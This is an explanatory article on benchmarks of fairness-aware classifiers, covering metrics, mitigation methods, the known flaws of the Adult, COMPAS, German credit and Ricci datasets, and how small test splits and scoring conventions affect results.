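# Comparisons of fairness-aware classifiers and the small test sets behind them

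## What does a comparison of fairness-aware classifiers measure?

Fairness-aware machine learning tries to keep automated decisions about people from differing unduly between groups such as women and men. Most of the work concerns binary classification, in which a program called a classifier learns from past cases to sort new ones into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. The characteristic that defines the groups (sex, race, age) is the protected attribute. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) dismisses deleting this attribute from the data as ineffective, because it can often be inferred from other features. Researchers have therefore written many algorithms that actively bring the groups' outcomes closer together, and since 2018 large studies have compared these algorithms on the same data.

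A comparison of fairness-aware classifiers scores every algorithm on accuracy and fairness. Accuracy is usually the share of cases that the classifier gets right. Fairness has many definitions. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, cite a tutorial that put the number at 21. The comparisons mostly use a handful of these, and one small example is enough to define them.

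### A loan example

Take 300 past borrowers, 200 men and 100 women, whose repayment is on record. A classifier gives each of them a score, and the bank would approve everyone whose score exceeds some threshold. The favourable class counts as "positive" throughout, so a borrower who repaid has a positive true label and an approval is a positive decision. Setting decisions against outcomes gives a confusion matrix for each group:

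| | Men, approved | Men, refused | Women, approved | Women, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 96 | 24 | 35 | 15 |
| Defaulted | 20 | 60 | 5 | 45 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is favourable, 120 of 200 men (0.60) and 50 of 100 women (0.50). The selection rate is the share of a group that the bank approves, 116 of 200 men (0.58) and 40 of 100 women (0.40). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of repayers who get the loan, 96 of 120 men (0.80) and 35 of 50 women (0.70). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters who get the loan, 20 of 80 men (0.25) and 5 of 50 women (0.10). A fairness gap is the difference between the groups in one of these rates, and a gap of zero means parity.

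| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | Gap in selection rate | 0.58 − 0.40 = 0.18 |
| Disparate impact ratio | One selection rate divided by the other | 0.40 / 0.58 = 0.69 |
| Equal opportunity difference | Gap in TPR | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 |
| Equalized odds difference | Larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR | 0.15 (the FPR gap) |

Demographic parity ignores who repaid. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could therefore satisfy it by approving qualified men and unqualified women at the same rate. A perfect classifier would fail it, because in this example that classifier approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women. Hardt and colleagues propose equalized odds, which requires the decision to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true label, so that TPR and FPR both match across groups. Equal opportunity relaxes this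 by requiring only the TPR to match, so people who pay back their loans should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to.

When base rates differ, a classifier generally cannot satisfy all of these measures. A group's selection rate is its base rate times its TPR, plus one minus its base rate, times its FPR. Groups with equal TPRs and equal FPRs but different base rates therefore have different selection rates, unless the TPR equals the FPR. A classifier with equal TPR and FPR is useless to the bank because it approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers.

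Calibration measures are based on outcomes among people who received the same decision, such as the share of approved applicants who repaid, which was 83% for men and 88% for women. Equal calibration also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ, and Friedler and colleagues saw this conflict in their runs. Otherwise, they found less variety than the number of definitions suggests. Measures based on error rates within groups correlated closely with one another, as did measures based on selection rates, so Friedler and colleagues proposed that one measure of each kind would be enough.

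The classifier above fails the disparate impact ratio's pass mark of 0.8, which comes from US employment law. Under 1978 guidelines still in the regulations of the EEOC (2024), the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints, a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The same paragraph adds that such a difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, adopt the four-fifths rule without that caveat.

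The benchmarks use 0.8 as a convention, and the rule's legal basis has since weakened. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the guidelines unconstitutional, and the federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule rescinding parts of the guidelines for November 2026.

### Three places to intervene

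A fairness method can change the training data (pre-processing), the training itself (in-processing) or the finished model's outputs (post-processing).

Reweighing is a simple case of pre-processing. It leaves every record as it is and gives each one a weight, which Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, derive from the idea that label and protected attribute ought to be independent. For a person in group s with training label y,

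w(s, y) = P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s, Y = y).

The numerator is how common the combination would be if sex and repayment were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. If the bank's training data had the same proportions as the 300 borrowers above, a woman who repaid would get the weight (1/3 × 170/300) / (50/300) = 1.13 and a man who repaid would get 0.94. Women who defaulted would get 0.87 and men who defaulted 1.08. After weighting, repayers make up 57% of both groups. Approval rates may still differ, because the classifier still uses income and job history, which may differ between the sexes. Agrawal and colleagues also explain that equal TPRs require one set of weights and equal FPRs another, so no single set delivers equalized odds.

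In-processing methods often add a fairness penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + η × fairness penalty.

The penalty grows with the gap between the groups, and η sets how much accuracy the algorithm may give up to shrink that gap. One method in the benchmark by Friedler and colleagues adds such a penalty to logistic regression, a standard classifier. Its default η is 1, and they tried values up to 300. The gap in yes-or-no decisions is hard to minimise directly because it jumps whenever a borderline case flips. Another method in the benchmark therefore uses a smoother substitute, the covariance between the protected attribute and a person's distance from the decision boundary.

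The simplest post-processing method sets a separate threshold for each group, which *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) calls a popular approach. Suppose the bank lowers the women's threshold until 40 of the 50 women who repaid get loans, and three more women who defaulted get them too. The TPR is now 0.80 for both sexes, so the equal opportunity difference is zero. The FPR gap falls from 0.15 to 0.09, and the disparate impact ratio rises to 0.48 / 0.58 = 0.83. Closing both error gaps at once is harder, and Hardt and colleagues show that it may require a lottery for applicants in a certain band of scores. Their procedure needs only the score and the group, with no retraining. But the bank must know each applicant's group when it decides, and two people with the same score can get different decisions.

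### The steps of a benchmark

Researchers begin a comparison by choosing datasets, nearly always public ones that record both an outcome and a protected attribute. They then prepare the data by dropping incomplete records, turning categories into numbers and often merging several groups into two, such as white and non-white. These choices affect the results. When Friedler and colleagues ran one pre-processing method with and without the merging, they found that merging consistently raised accuracy for support vector machines but hardly changed it for most other classifiers. Earlier papers had often combined their own data preparation with their own algorithm, which made the two effects hard to separate, so Friedler and colleagues gave every method the same prepared data.

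Researchers then divide the data into a training part and a test split, which they hold back for measurement. There is no standard proportion. Friedler and colleagues trained on two-thirds of each dataset and tested on the remaining third, with ten random divisions. Jones and colleagues divided each of their smaller real datasets in half, in five separate divisions. For the largest, they used three divisions and trained on only a fifth of the records each time. Agrawal and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, in which the data is cut into ten parts and each part serves once as the test split. They did this ten times, with a fresh cut each time, which gave them 100 test splits per experiment.

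The researchers fit ordinary classifiers on each training part as a baseline, then fit the fairness-aware ones. Many fairness methods have a setting, like η above, that controls how strongly they enforce fairness, and researchers must choose its value. Jones and colleagues first tuned each model's other settings for predictive performance with the fairness setting at zero. They then raised it in steps to full strength, training a new model at each step where the method allowed it. Agrawal and colleagues left the underlying classifier's settings at their defaults so that tuning could not explain any difference between experiments. This makes the comparison cleaner but is further from how a bank would build a model.

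Someone also has to choose the threshold that turns scores into decisions, and Jones and colleagues examined this choice unusually thoroughly. They evaluated models at a fixed threshold of 0.5, at the threshold that approved about 20% of people, and over all thresholds at once. For the last evaluation, they averaged performance and fairness separately over every threshold and dial setting, then took the harmonic mean of the two averages, which they called fair efficiency. The choice of threshold matters a good deal. At a 20% approval rate, which is roughly the situation of a lender with a fixed budget, most models that had undergone fairness pre-processing still fell short of the 0.8 mark.

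The researchers then compute accuracy and the fairness measures on the test split. Like accuracy, a gap measured on the training data doesn't show how the classifier will perform on new people, because the algorithm may have met its fairness constraint by fitting chance features of the training sample. With group-specific thresholds, for example, the bank could pick the women's threshold so that exactly 40 of these 50 repayers pass. The gap would then be zero by construction, but a different number of the next 50 would almost certainly pass.

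Agrawal and colleagues tested reweighing, an equalized-odds post-processor and a more general post-processor of their own on new data in nine experiments. On many test splits, the treated model was less fair than the untreated one, which they attribute to overfitting. The choice of fairness measure may explain part of this, since six of the nine experiments used a measure that neither reweighing nor the equalized-odds method aims at. Even so, the parity a method is designed to achieve on its training data clearly did not carry over automatically to new data.

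In the theory behind the thresholds, Hardt and colleagues assume that the joint distribution of decision, group and outcome is known. They argue that samples determine its eight parameters very accurately when groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced. But in the loan example, the women's TPR is calculated from 50 people, so each person's decision changes it by 0.02. This is why the last step of a benchmark is to repeat everything from the data split onwards and report the average, ideally with the spread.

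### Why figures from two papers may not match

Papers use the same name for different formulas. The table below applies several published conventions to the selection rates in the loan example, and then to the reverse case, in which the bank approves 58% of women and 40% of men.

| Convention | Men favoured | Women favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference (Jones and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
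| 1 minus the signed difference (Friedler and colleagues) | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| Women's rate divided by men's (Friedler and colleagues) | 0.69 | 1.45 |
| Smaller rate divided by larger (Jones and colleagues, Agrawal and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Fairness metrics based on error rates also have more than one definition. Jones and colleagues define equality of opportunity as 1 minus the absolute TPR gap, which gives the example a score of 0.90. A paper that reports the gap itself would give 0.10. The ratio of the TPRs, which Agrawal and colleagues prefer, is 0.875. Equalized odds began as a condition that a classifier either meets or fails, so later researchers have had to choose how to express it as a number. In the example, the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps is 0.15, and their average is 0.125.

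Some of these differences are only relabelling, and a reader can convert one figure into the other. Whether a study keeps or drops the sign of a gap is a worse problem when it averages over splits, because a reader can't recover one average from the other. For example, gaps of +0.05 and −0.05 on two splits average to zero if the study keeps the signs and to 0.05 if it drops them.

The choice between ratio and difference can also affect a study's conclusions. Jones and colleagues report that high values of equal opportunity were easier to reach than high values of disparate impact. But they score equal opportunity as 1 minus a difference and disparate impact as a ratio. For any two rates a ≤ b, the difference-based score is at least as high as the ratio, exceeding it by (1 − b)(1 − a/b). The selection rates in the loan example score 0.82 on the difference-based scale and 0.69 as a ratio. At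 least some of the advantage they found for equal opportunity therefore comes from how the two measures are scored.

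## Which datasets do the comparisons use, and what is wrong with them?

Published comparisons use records of real people, unlike the loan example, whose 300 borrowers are invented. They mostly use the same three groups: Americans who answered a government survey in 1994, defendants in one Florida county in 2013 and 2014, and customers of a German bank in the 1970s. Friedler and colleagues also used the exam results of 118 firefighters.

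| Dataset | Where and when | Rows | What the classifier predicts | Usual protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | United States, 1994 | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race |
| COMPAS | Broward County, Florida, 2013–2016 | 7,214 | Re-arrest within two years | Race, sex |
| German credit | Southern Germany, 1973–1975 | 1,000 | Repayment as agreed | Sex, age |
| Ricci | New Haven, Connecticut, 2003 | 118 | Passing a promotion exam | Race |

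In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness from major conferences and workshops between 2014 and mid-2021. Adult appeared in 118 of them, COMPAS in 81 and German credit in 35. They found 226 datasets, more than a hundred of which appeared only once. Since the 558 articles include work on images, text and search engines, Adult, COMPAS and German credit must appear in a larger share of the papers that classify people using tabular data, as the comparisons do.

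### Adult

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker prepared the Adult dataset to test machine learning programs and donated it in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive at the University of California, Irvine. Each row describes a person who answered the US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey in March 1994 and gives 14 attributes, including age, education, occupation, sex and race. Fairness researchers began using the dataset in 2009, partly because it records protected attributes.

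The data behind Adult are good, because the Census Bureau designed its sample to represent the population and sent trained interviewers to collect the answers. The flaws that Fabris and colleagues list in the records are mostly tolerable: about 7% of rows have missing values, people tend to under-report income, and the file caps capital gains at $99,999. They criticize the prediction task more strongly, calling it contrived. Nobody awards people an income above $50,000, so a "selection rate" on Adult is only the share of a group that the classifier predicts will have a high income.

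The $50,000 cut-off is a bigger problem. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) places $50,000 at the 76th percentile of incomes overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A classifier that predicted a low income for every woman would therefore be right for 89% of them. A standard logistic regression got 85% of all cases right, but 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. In most applications, by contrast, models do worse on disadvantaged groups.

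Ding and colleagues tested how fairness results on Adult change with the income cut-off. The file records only whether a person earned more than $50,000, so they had to find the original survey records. They matched Adult's columns to the survey's variables, with exact matches for 13 of 15, and obtained 49,531 rows that included actual incomes. They then varied the cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000. At each value they trained gradient-boosted decision trees (a strong standard classifier for tabular data) and applied one pre-processing, one in-processing and one post-processing method.

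The results depended heavily on the income cut-off. Reaching demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. When the in-processing method enforced demographic parity, the gap in TPR grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At high cut-offs, so few people had a positive label that the confidence intervals around the TPR gap were too wide to compare methods meaningfully. A finding on Adult that fairness reduces accuracy only slightly may therefore be specific to the $50,000 cut-off and to 1994.

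As a replacement, Ding and colleagues built five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a much larger census survey that recipients must answer by law. The table shows the 2018 national versions.

| Task | What the classifier predicts | Rows | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner label | Accuracy of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
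| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance, among people under 65 with low incomes | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address a year earlier, ages 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Being employed, ages 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

ACSIncome keeps Adult's $50,000 cut-off so that it can replace Adult, although versions with other cut-offs exist. Because incomes had risen, about 37% of the people in its 2018 data earned more than $50,000, compared with 24% in Adult. Researchers can also use the data for each state and Puerto Rico separately, for each year from 2014 to 2018. When Ding and colleagues did so, the same fairness method had very different effects in different states, and a model trained in one state could become more or less fair when used in another. Larger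 datasets did not necessarily have smaller gaps between groups.

These tasks are newer and larger than Adult and avoid its extreme cut-off, but their labels still don't record decisions. Neither an income nor a commute of more than 20 minutes is a favourable outcome that somebody grants. ACSMobility is also so hard to predict that the boosted trees barely do better than guessing the same label for everyone.

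### COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that some US courts use to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of defendants in Broward County and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. It concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reproduces the central figures. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 44.8% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied with measures by which the score looked fair, and the dispute did much to launch research on algorithmic fairness.

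Fairness researchers have since used ProPublica's files to train new classifiers that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, based on age, charges and criminal history. The favourable label is no new arrest.

Courts care about new offences, but the COMPAS data record only arrests. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that the difference between the two is tied to race, because police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 of 1,000 Black defendants and 400 of 1,000 white defendants commit a new offence, and that police arrest 300 of the Black offenders and 200 of the white ones. A classifier that predicts arrest perfectly has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, so its equalized odds difference is zero. Yet it gives the unfavourable label to 75% of Black reoffenders and only 50% of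 white ones.

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by counting only arrests for violent crime, where they expect police discretion to matter less. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) undermines this approach with evidence that the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes also varies with the offender's race.

Most of the features that classifiers use for prediction have the same weakness, because they summarise past arrests and convictions. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, as saying that she learned little from three past arrests on a Black man's record, because police there arrested Black men all the time for trivial things. Three arrests on a white man's record looked serious to her. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law article, cites a similar argument by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko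 and Goel that a given arrest record should suggest less future offending if the person lives in a heavily policed area.

Race is recorded unreliably in such data. Officers often assign it, and in one study that Bao and colleagues cite, officers' entries were inconsistent for everyone except people they had recorded as Black. Selection is also a problem, because only people who are free can be arrested again, and ProPublica's files do not show clearly who was in jail before trial. Statistical methods for noisy labels need an estimate of the noise, but nobody has the record of who really reoffended that is needed to make one. Bao and colleagues conclude that such data is a poor basis for benchmarking.

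ProPublica also made an error that is easier to fix. Its criminal records ran to 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two full years only if they were screened with COMPAS by 1 April 2014. It correctly dropped people screened later who had no new arrest, but kept 998 who did have one. According to Barenstein, this raised the two-year re-arrest rate in the file from 36.2% to 45.1%. The rate rose from 43% to 51% for Black defendants and from 30% to 39% for white defendants.

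How much this matters depends on the measure. The 3,963 people with no arrest within two years are the same in both versions, so any rate that Barenstein computes among them is unchanged. Among those with a new arrest, 62% of the 998 extra people scored medium or high, against 63% of the others, so that rate barely changes either. ProPublica's headline finding therefore still holds. Calibration changes more, with the share of medium- and high-scoring defendants who had a new arrest falling from 61% to 52%.

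Barenstein did these calculations for the existing COMPAS score. A new classifier also learns from the faulty file, where everyone screened after 1 April 2014 has a new arrest. If its inputs include the screening date, or anything correlated with it, the classifier can learn a pattern that exists only because of ProPublica's mistake.

In ProPublica's version of the dataset, 49% of Black defendants and 61% of white defendants have the favourable label. Even a classifier that predicted every label correctly would therefore have a disparate impact ratio of about 0.80, right at the four-fifths threshold usually used as the pass mark.

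### German credit

German credit describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. The label is good for the 700 loans whose borrowers complied with the contract and bad for the other 300. Unlike Adult, the dataset comes from a decision that banks really make, but it is half a century old.

The bank had already approved all 1,000 borrowers in the sample, so the data contains no one it turned away. Whoever assembled the sample also included far more bad loans than the bank normally had, to make the two classes less uneven. The 30% default rate is therefore artificial, which distorts accuracy and selection rates because they depend on the mix of good and bad borrowers. Rates computed within one class, such as the TPR, can be unaffected by this kind of oversampling.

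For decades, users of the German Credit dataset relied on a badly wrong description of its columns. The statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the errors through German-language sources in 2019, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository has offered a corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019), since November of that year. The old description reversed the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a German bank appeared to be German. As Fabris and colleagues point out, this mistake does not change numerical results, because an algorithm handles a column the same way whatever its codes mean. It does affect anyone who tries to explain a model's decisions.

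The error about sex is worse. The data records sex only in a column that combines it with marital status. One code in that column, A92, covers both single men and women who were married, separated or divorced, and nobody can tell the two groups apart from the data. No code clearly covers widowed women. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's original page assigned each code to a single sex, with A92 for women, and researchers used the codes to sort borrowers into men and women.

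A fairness gap "between men and women" on German credit is therefore a gap between two groups of unknown composition. Shrinking it may still show that an algorithm's optimisation works, but the result has no bearing on women's access to credit. Age has its own column, so it does not have this problem. Friedler and colleagues used both sex and age, dividing age at 25 years.

### Ricci

The Ricci data comes from a lawsuit. In 2003 the city of New Haven held exams for firefighters who wanted to become lieutenants or captains, then discarded the results because few Black and Hispanic candidates had done well enough for promotion. A group of mostly white firefighters sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in 2009. According to the Court's opinion, 68 of the 118 candidates were white, 27 were Black and 23 were Hispanic. Of the white candidates, 41 passed, compared with 15 of the other 50.

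Friedler and colleagues describe the task as predicting the original promotion decision, which they define as a combined score of at least 70. But 70 was only the pass mark, and 56 candidates reached it when the city had 15 vacancies. The combined score is also one of the dataset's five attributes, so a classifier that sees it can get every case right by learning the threshold of 70. This makes the learning task nearly trivial, and any fairness method that changes those correct predictions must make them less accurate.

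### How many people stand behind each rate

The women's TPR in the loan example was calculated from 50 people. The next table shows how many people the smaller group's TPR and FPR are calculated from in each dataset. It assumes that a third of the data goes to the test split, as in Friedler and colleagues' comparison, and that the split preserves the proportions of groups and labels. A random split would give slightly different numbers each time. The counts for Adult and German credit come from the public files, those for COMPAS from Barenstein's two versions of ProPublica's file, and those for Ricci from the Supreme Court's opinion.

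| Dataset and smaller group | Total rows | Test rows | Smaller group in test split | …with favourable true label | …with unfavourable true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 48,842 | 16,281 | 5,397 | 590 | 4,808 |
| Adult, Black people | 48,842 | 16,281 | 1,562 | 189 | 1,373 |
| COMPAS as released, white defendants | 7,214 | 2,405 | 818 | 496 | 322 |
| COMPAS corrected, white defendants | 6,216 | 2,072 | 711 | 496 | 215 |
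| German credit, borrowers with the "female" code | 1,000 | 333 | 103 | 67 | 36 |
| German credit, borrowers aged 25 or under | 1,000 | 333 | 63 | 37 | 27 |
| Ricci, Black and Hispanic candidates | 118 | 39 | 17 | 5 | 12 |

The two right-hand columns give the number of cases used to calculate the TPR and the FPR. Adult has 16,281 test cases, but the women's TPR depends on only 590 of them because so few women earned more than $50,000. In German credit, the FPR for young borrowers depends on 27 people. Ricci's smaller group has only five passing candidates, so changing the decision for one of them moves the group's TPR by 20 percentage points.

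Many real test splits are smaller than this. Friedler and colleagues took only Adult's training file and removed incomplete rows, which left 30,162 people and made every Adult cell nearly 40% smaller. Agrawal and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, in which one test split of German credit would hold about 11 young borrowers with good loans and eight with bad ones. By contrast, a third of ACSIncome is about 555,000 people.

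### Why researchers still use them

Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, reviewed 95 software engineering papers, with searches up to September 2025. Adult appeared in 48 of them, German credit in 37 and COMPAS in 30. German credit ranked second although its sex variable is known to be unusable. Comparing these figures with the earlier survey can't show a trend, because the two cover different fields, and some of the 95 papers are older than the main criticisms.

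Papers from 2026 still use these datasets. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares conventional fairness methods with large language models on Adult, COMPAS and Credit, which is a set of 30,000 credit card accounts, not German credit. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) uses all three of the old datasets to examine language models trained with differential privacy. It compares men with women on German credit, although the corrected code table had appeared more than six years earlier.

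Tenorio and colleagues also balance their test sets, so that the 300 people from German credit fall into four equal cells of 75. This avoids very small cells but removes the difference in base rates that makes demographic parity hard to combine with accuracy. Li and colleagues tested language-model methods on both balanced and unbalanced sets and found that balancing improved the fairness scores by 36% to 138%. A good score on a balanced set may therefore not carry over to a real population.

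Researchers who keep using the old datasets most often give comparability with earlier work as their reason. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts Bao and colleagues' concerns about COMPAS but still uses it, because the paper's method improves on one that other researchers had already demonstrated on COMPAS. It presents the results only as a technical comparison. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) uses COMPAS because it is familiar and because of the existing research on it.

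That is reasonable when someone reruns an older method on identical data. It is a much weaker reason to think figures in different papers are comparable, because papers use different versions of the same dataset. For COMPAS, Friedler and colleagues use 6,167 people and Li and colleagues use 6,172, while ProPublica's two-year file has 7,214. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) lists 18,610 records, the number of people whose scores ProPublica obtained before any filtering. Adult has 30,162 rows in one comparison and 48,842 in another. A fair comparison requires running all the methods again on the same prepared rows, which is possible with any dataset.

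Fabris and colleagues note that when the data is familiar, readers can at least be sure nobody made it up to suit the algorithm. But a researcher who can choose between three datasets, two or three protected attributes and several ways of cleaning the files can still look for a combination that makes their algorithm look good.

For years the old datasets were hard to replace because they are free and record protected attributes, but this is now a much weaker reason to use them. Ding and colleagues released a Python package that downloads their census tasks, and Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, provide a package that fetches and prepares 44 datasets. Data on real decisions is still scarce. The census tasks can easily replace Adult, but they don't cover loans or bail. For those subjects, a researcher may have to look for data on the particular problem or, as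 Bao and colleagues suggest, build a careful simulation. Some comparisons use both old and new data. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of in-processing methods, uses Adult, COMPAS and German credit alongside the newer census tasks, which keeps it comparable with earlier work without relying only on the old datasets.

Computing demands limit some studies. Training a slow algorithm dozens of times on 1.6 million rows takes far longer than on a thousand, and a language model needs a separate query for every test case. But researchers can train on a sample of a large dataset. Training on 30,000 people from ACSIncome takes roughly as much computing as training on Adult. Conventional classifiers then need very little computing to score new cases, so the test split can still include hundreds of thousands of people.

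## Does any method win across datasets?

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected 341 publications on making classifiers fairer. None of the large comparisons has found a method that does best wherever researchers tried it. These comparisons also disagree about which methods come closest, partly because they tested different ones.

Two of the comparisons, both with the same first author, come from software engineering, where researchers treat unfairness as a kind of bug. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often fairness methods help and how often they do harm. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked at which groups gain and which lose. The table lists both with the other large comparisons of conventional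 methods.

| Study | Fairness methods | Datasets | Random splits per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedler and colleagues, 2018 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Jones and colleagues, 2020 | 21 pipelines | 3 real, 4 synthetic | 3 to 5 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | 17 | 5 | 50 |
| *FFB*, 2023 | 7 | 14 | 10 for the ordinary classifier |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| Simson and colleagues, 2025 | 7 | 44 | 5 |

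### The early comparisons

Friedler and colleagues tested four fairness methods against four ordinary classifiers. The disparate impact remover, a pre-processing method, adjusts each feature to have the same distribution in both groups, so that income alone no longer shows whether an applicant is a woman. Another method trains a separate naive Bayes model (a simple probabilistic classifier) for each group and adjusts the probabilities in small steps until the groups' selection rates are equal. The other two were the logistic regression with a fairness penalty and the covariance method. The datasets were Adult, German credit, Ricci and two versions of COMPAS, one of which counts only re-arrests for violent crime and covers 4,010 people.

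No algorithm was both fairer and more accurate than the others on all five datasets. The results of a single algorithm also varied a great deal across the ten random splits, and Friedler and colleagues believed they were the first to report this. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the covariance method arguably had the best balance of accuracy and fairness. But its disparate impact ratio varied so much between splits that they thought the method might be a poor choice.

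They also found that accuracy rose and fell with the fairness measures based on error rates, and much less with those based on selection rates. They concluded that the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy mainly concerns demographic parity, but they illustrated this with only two pairs of dataset and algorithm.

Jones and colleagues compared 28 pipelines, none of which used post-processing. Seven were ordinary classifiers, 14 combined each of those classifiers with either reweighing or the disparate impact remover, and the other seven used feature selection or in-processing. The real datasets were Adult, German credit and the Titanic passenger list, where the task is to predict who survived. They also generated four synthetic datasets of 10,000 rows, in which the protected attribute affected the label either directly or through other features.

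The ordinary classifiers nearly always had a disparate impact ratio below 0.8. Pre-processing raised the ratio in most cases and lowered accuracy and precision by a median of less than 0.02. Getting the ratio above 0.8 usually lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 0.04 compared with the most accurate ordinary model. On the Titanic dataset, it lowered accuracy by 0.13 or 0.16, depending on the threshold. A large drop is expected there because the survival rates of men and women differed by 51 percentage points, and a classifier can't select both at similar rates without making many mistakes.

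Jones and colleagues then looked for the most accurate model with a ratio above 0.8 on both training and test data. These were the winners on the real datasets:

| Task | Threshold of 0.5 | About 20% selected |
|---|---|---|
| German credit, sex | Reweighing with boosted trees | Neural network with fairness penalty |
| Titanic, sex | Covariance method | Reweighing with logistic regression |
| Adult, sex | Neural network with fairness penalty | Covariance method |
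| Adult, race | Covariance method | Covariance method |

The study had eight tasks, including those on synthetic datasets, and only Adult with race had the same winner at both thresholds. The version of the covariance method that minimises the covariance while limiting the loss in predictive performance came closest to winning overall. It won five of the eight tasks when about 20% of people were selected, although the published figures come from each winner's most accurate repetition.

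### What fair efficiency hides

A comparison that depends so much on the threshold is awkward for a practitioner who hasn't chosen one yet. Jones and colleagues meant fair efficiency as a way round this. If λ is the strength of the fairness setting and τ the threshold, both running from 0 to 1, the average of a score m is

K_m = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ m(λ, τ) dτ dλ.

With K_p for predictive performance and K_f for fairness, fair efficiency is

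Θ = 2 K_p K_f / (K_p + K_f).

They measure performance as 2 × AUC − 1, where AUC is the chance that a random person with a positive label scores higher than a random person with a negative one. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so they average it over λ only.

Although most of the ordinary classifiers had failed the 0.8 mark, by this measure they were about as good as the fairness-aware ones. This may be partly because the average includes thresholds nobody would use. If a bank approves everyone or refuses everyone, the TPRs of men and women are equal, and equal opportunity scores a perfect 1.

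A model's fair efficiency can rise even when its ranking of people stays the same. Suppose a model's scores run from 0 to 1, its average equal opportunity score over all thresholds is 0.85, and 2 × AUC − 1 is 0.60. Its fair efficiency is 0.70. Compressing all the scores into the range from 0.4 to 0.6, while keeping their order and relative spacing, makes every threshold outside that range approve everyone or no one. As a result, 80% of thresholds score 1, the average rises to 0.97, and fair efficiency rises to 0.74. The bank can still make exactly the same sets of decisions as before.

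Averaging over λ can also misrepresent a method. Two pipelines that treat fairness as a constraint on training scored badly because they were fair only over a small range of λ. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't necessarily make them ineffective, and a user would pick a value in that range. Accuracy and fairness are averaged separately, so a method can score well on both by being accurate at one extreme of λ and fair at the other, even if no single value gives both.

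Jones and colleagues used the Brier score to test whether the models' outputs still work as probabilities, which fair efficiency and accuracy at one threshold don't measure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). The best-calibrated models were always ordinary ones, with Brier scores under 0.22. On Adult and the Titanic, the worst fairness-aware model scored more than 0.41 higher than the best ordinary one. Predicting 0.5 for everyone would score 0.25, so a lender that sets interest rates from predicted risk could not use such a model as it stands.

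### How often the methods help

Chen and colleagues made the comparison much larger in 2022. They tested 12 methods, which they counted as 17 because they ran three of them with two or three different fairness targets. They used Adult, COMPAS and German credit, and added a Portuguese bank's marketing records and a US survey of medical spending. They paired datasets with protected attributes to make eight tasks and trained seven classifiers on each, including four neural networks. They ran each of the resulting 938 combinations of method, task and classifier on 50 random splits, holding back 30% of the data for testing.

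A change counted as significant if a standard rank test gave a p-value below 0.05 across the 50 runs. All 50 runs split data from the same people, so a significant result means that the difference recurs when the same data is split again. It is weaker evidence that the difference would appear with new people.

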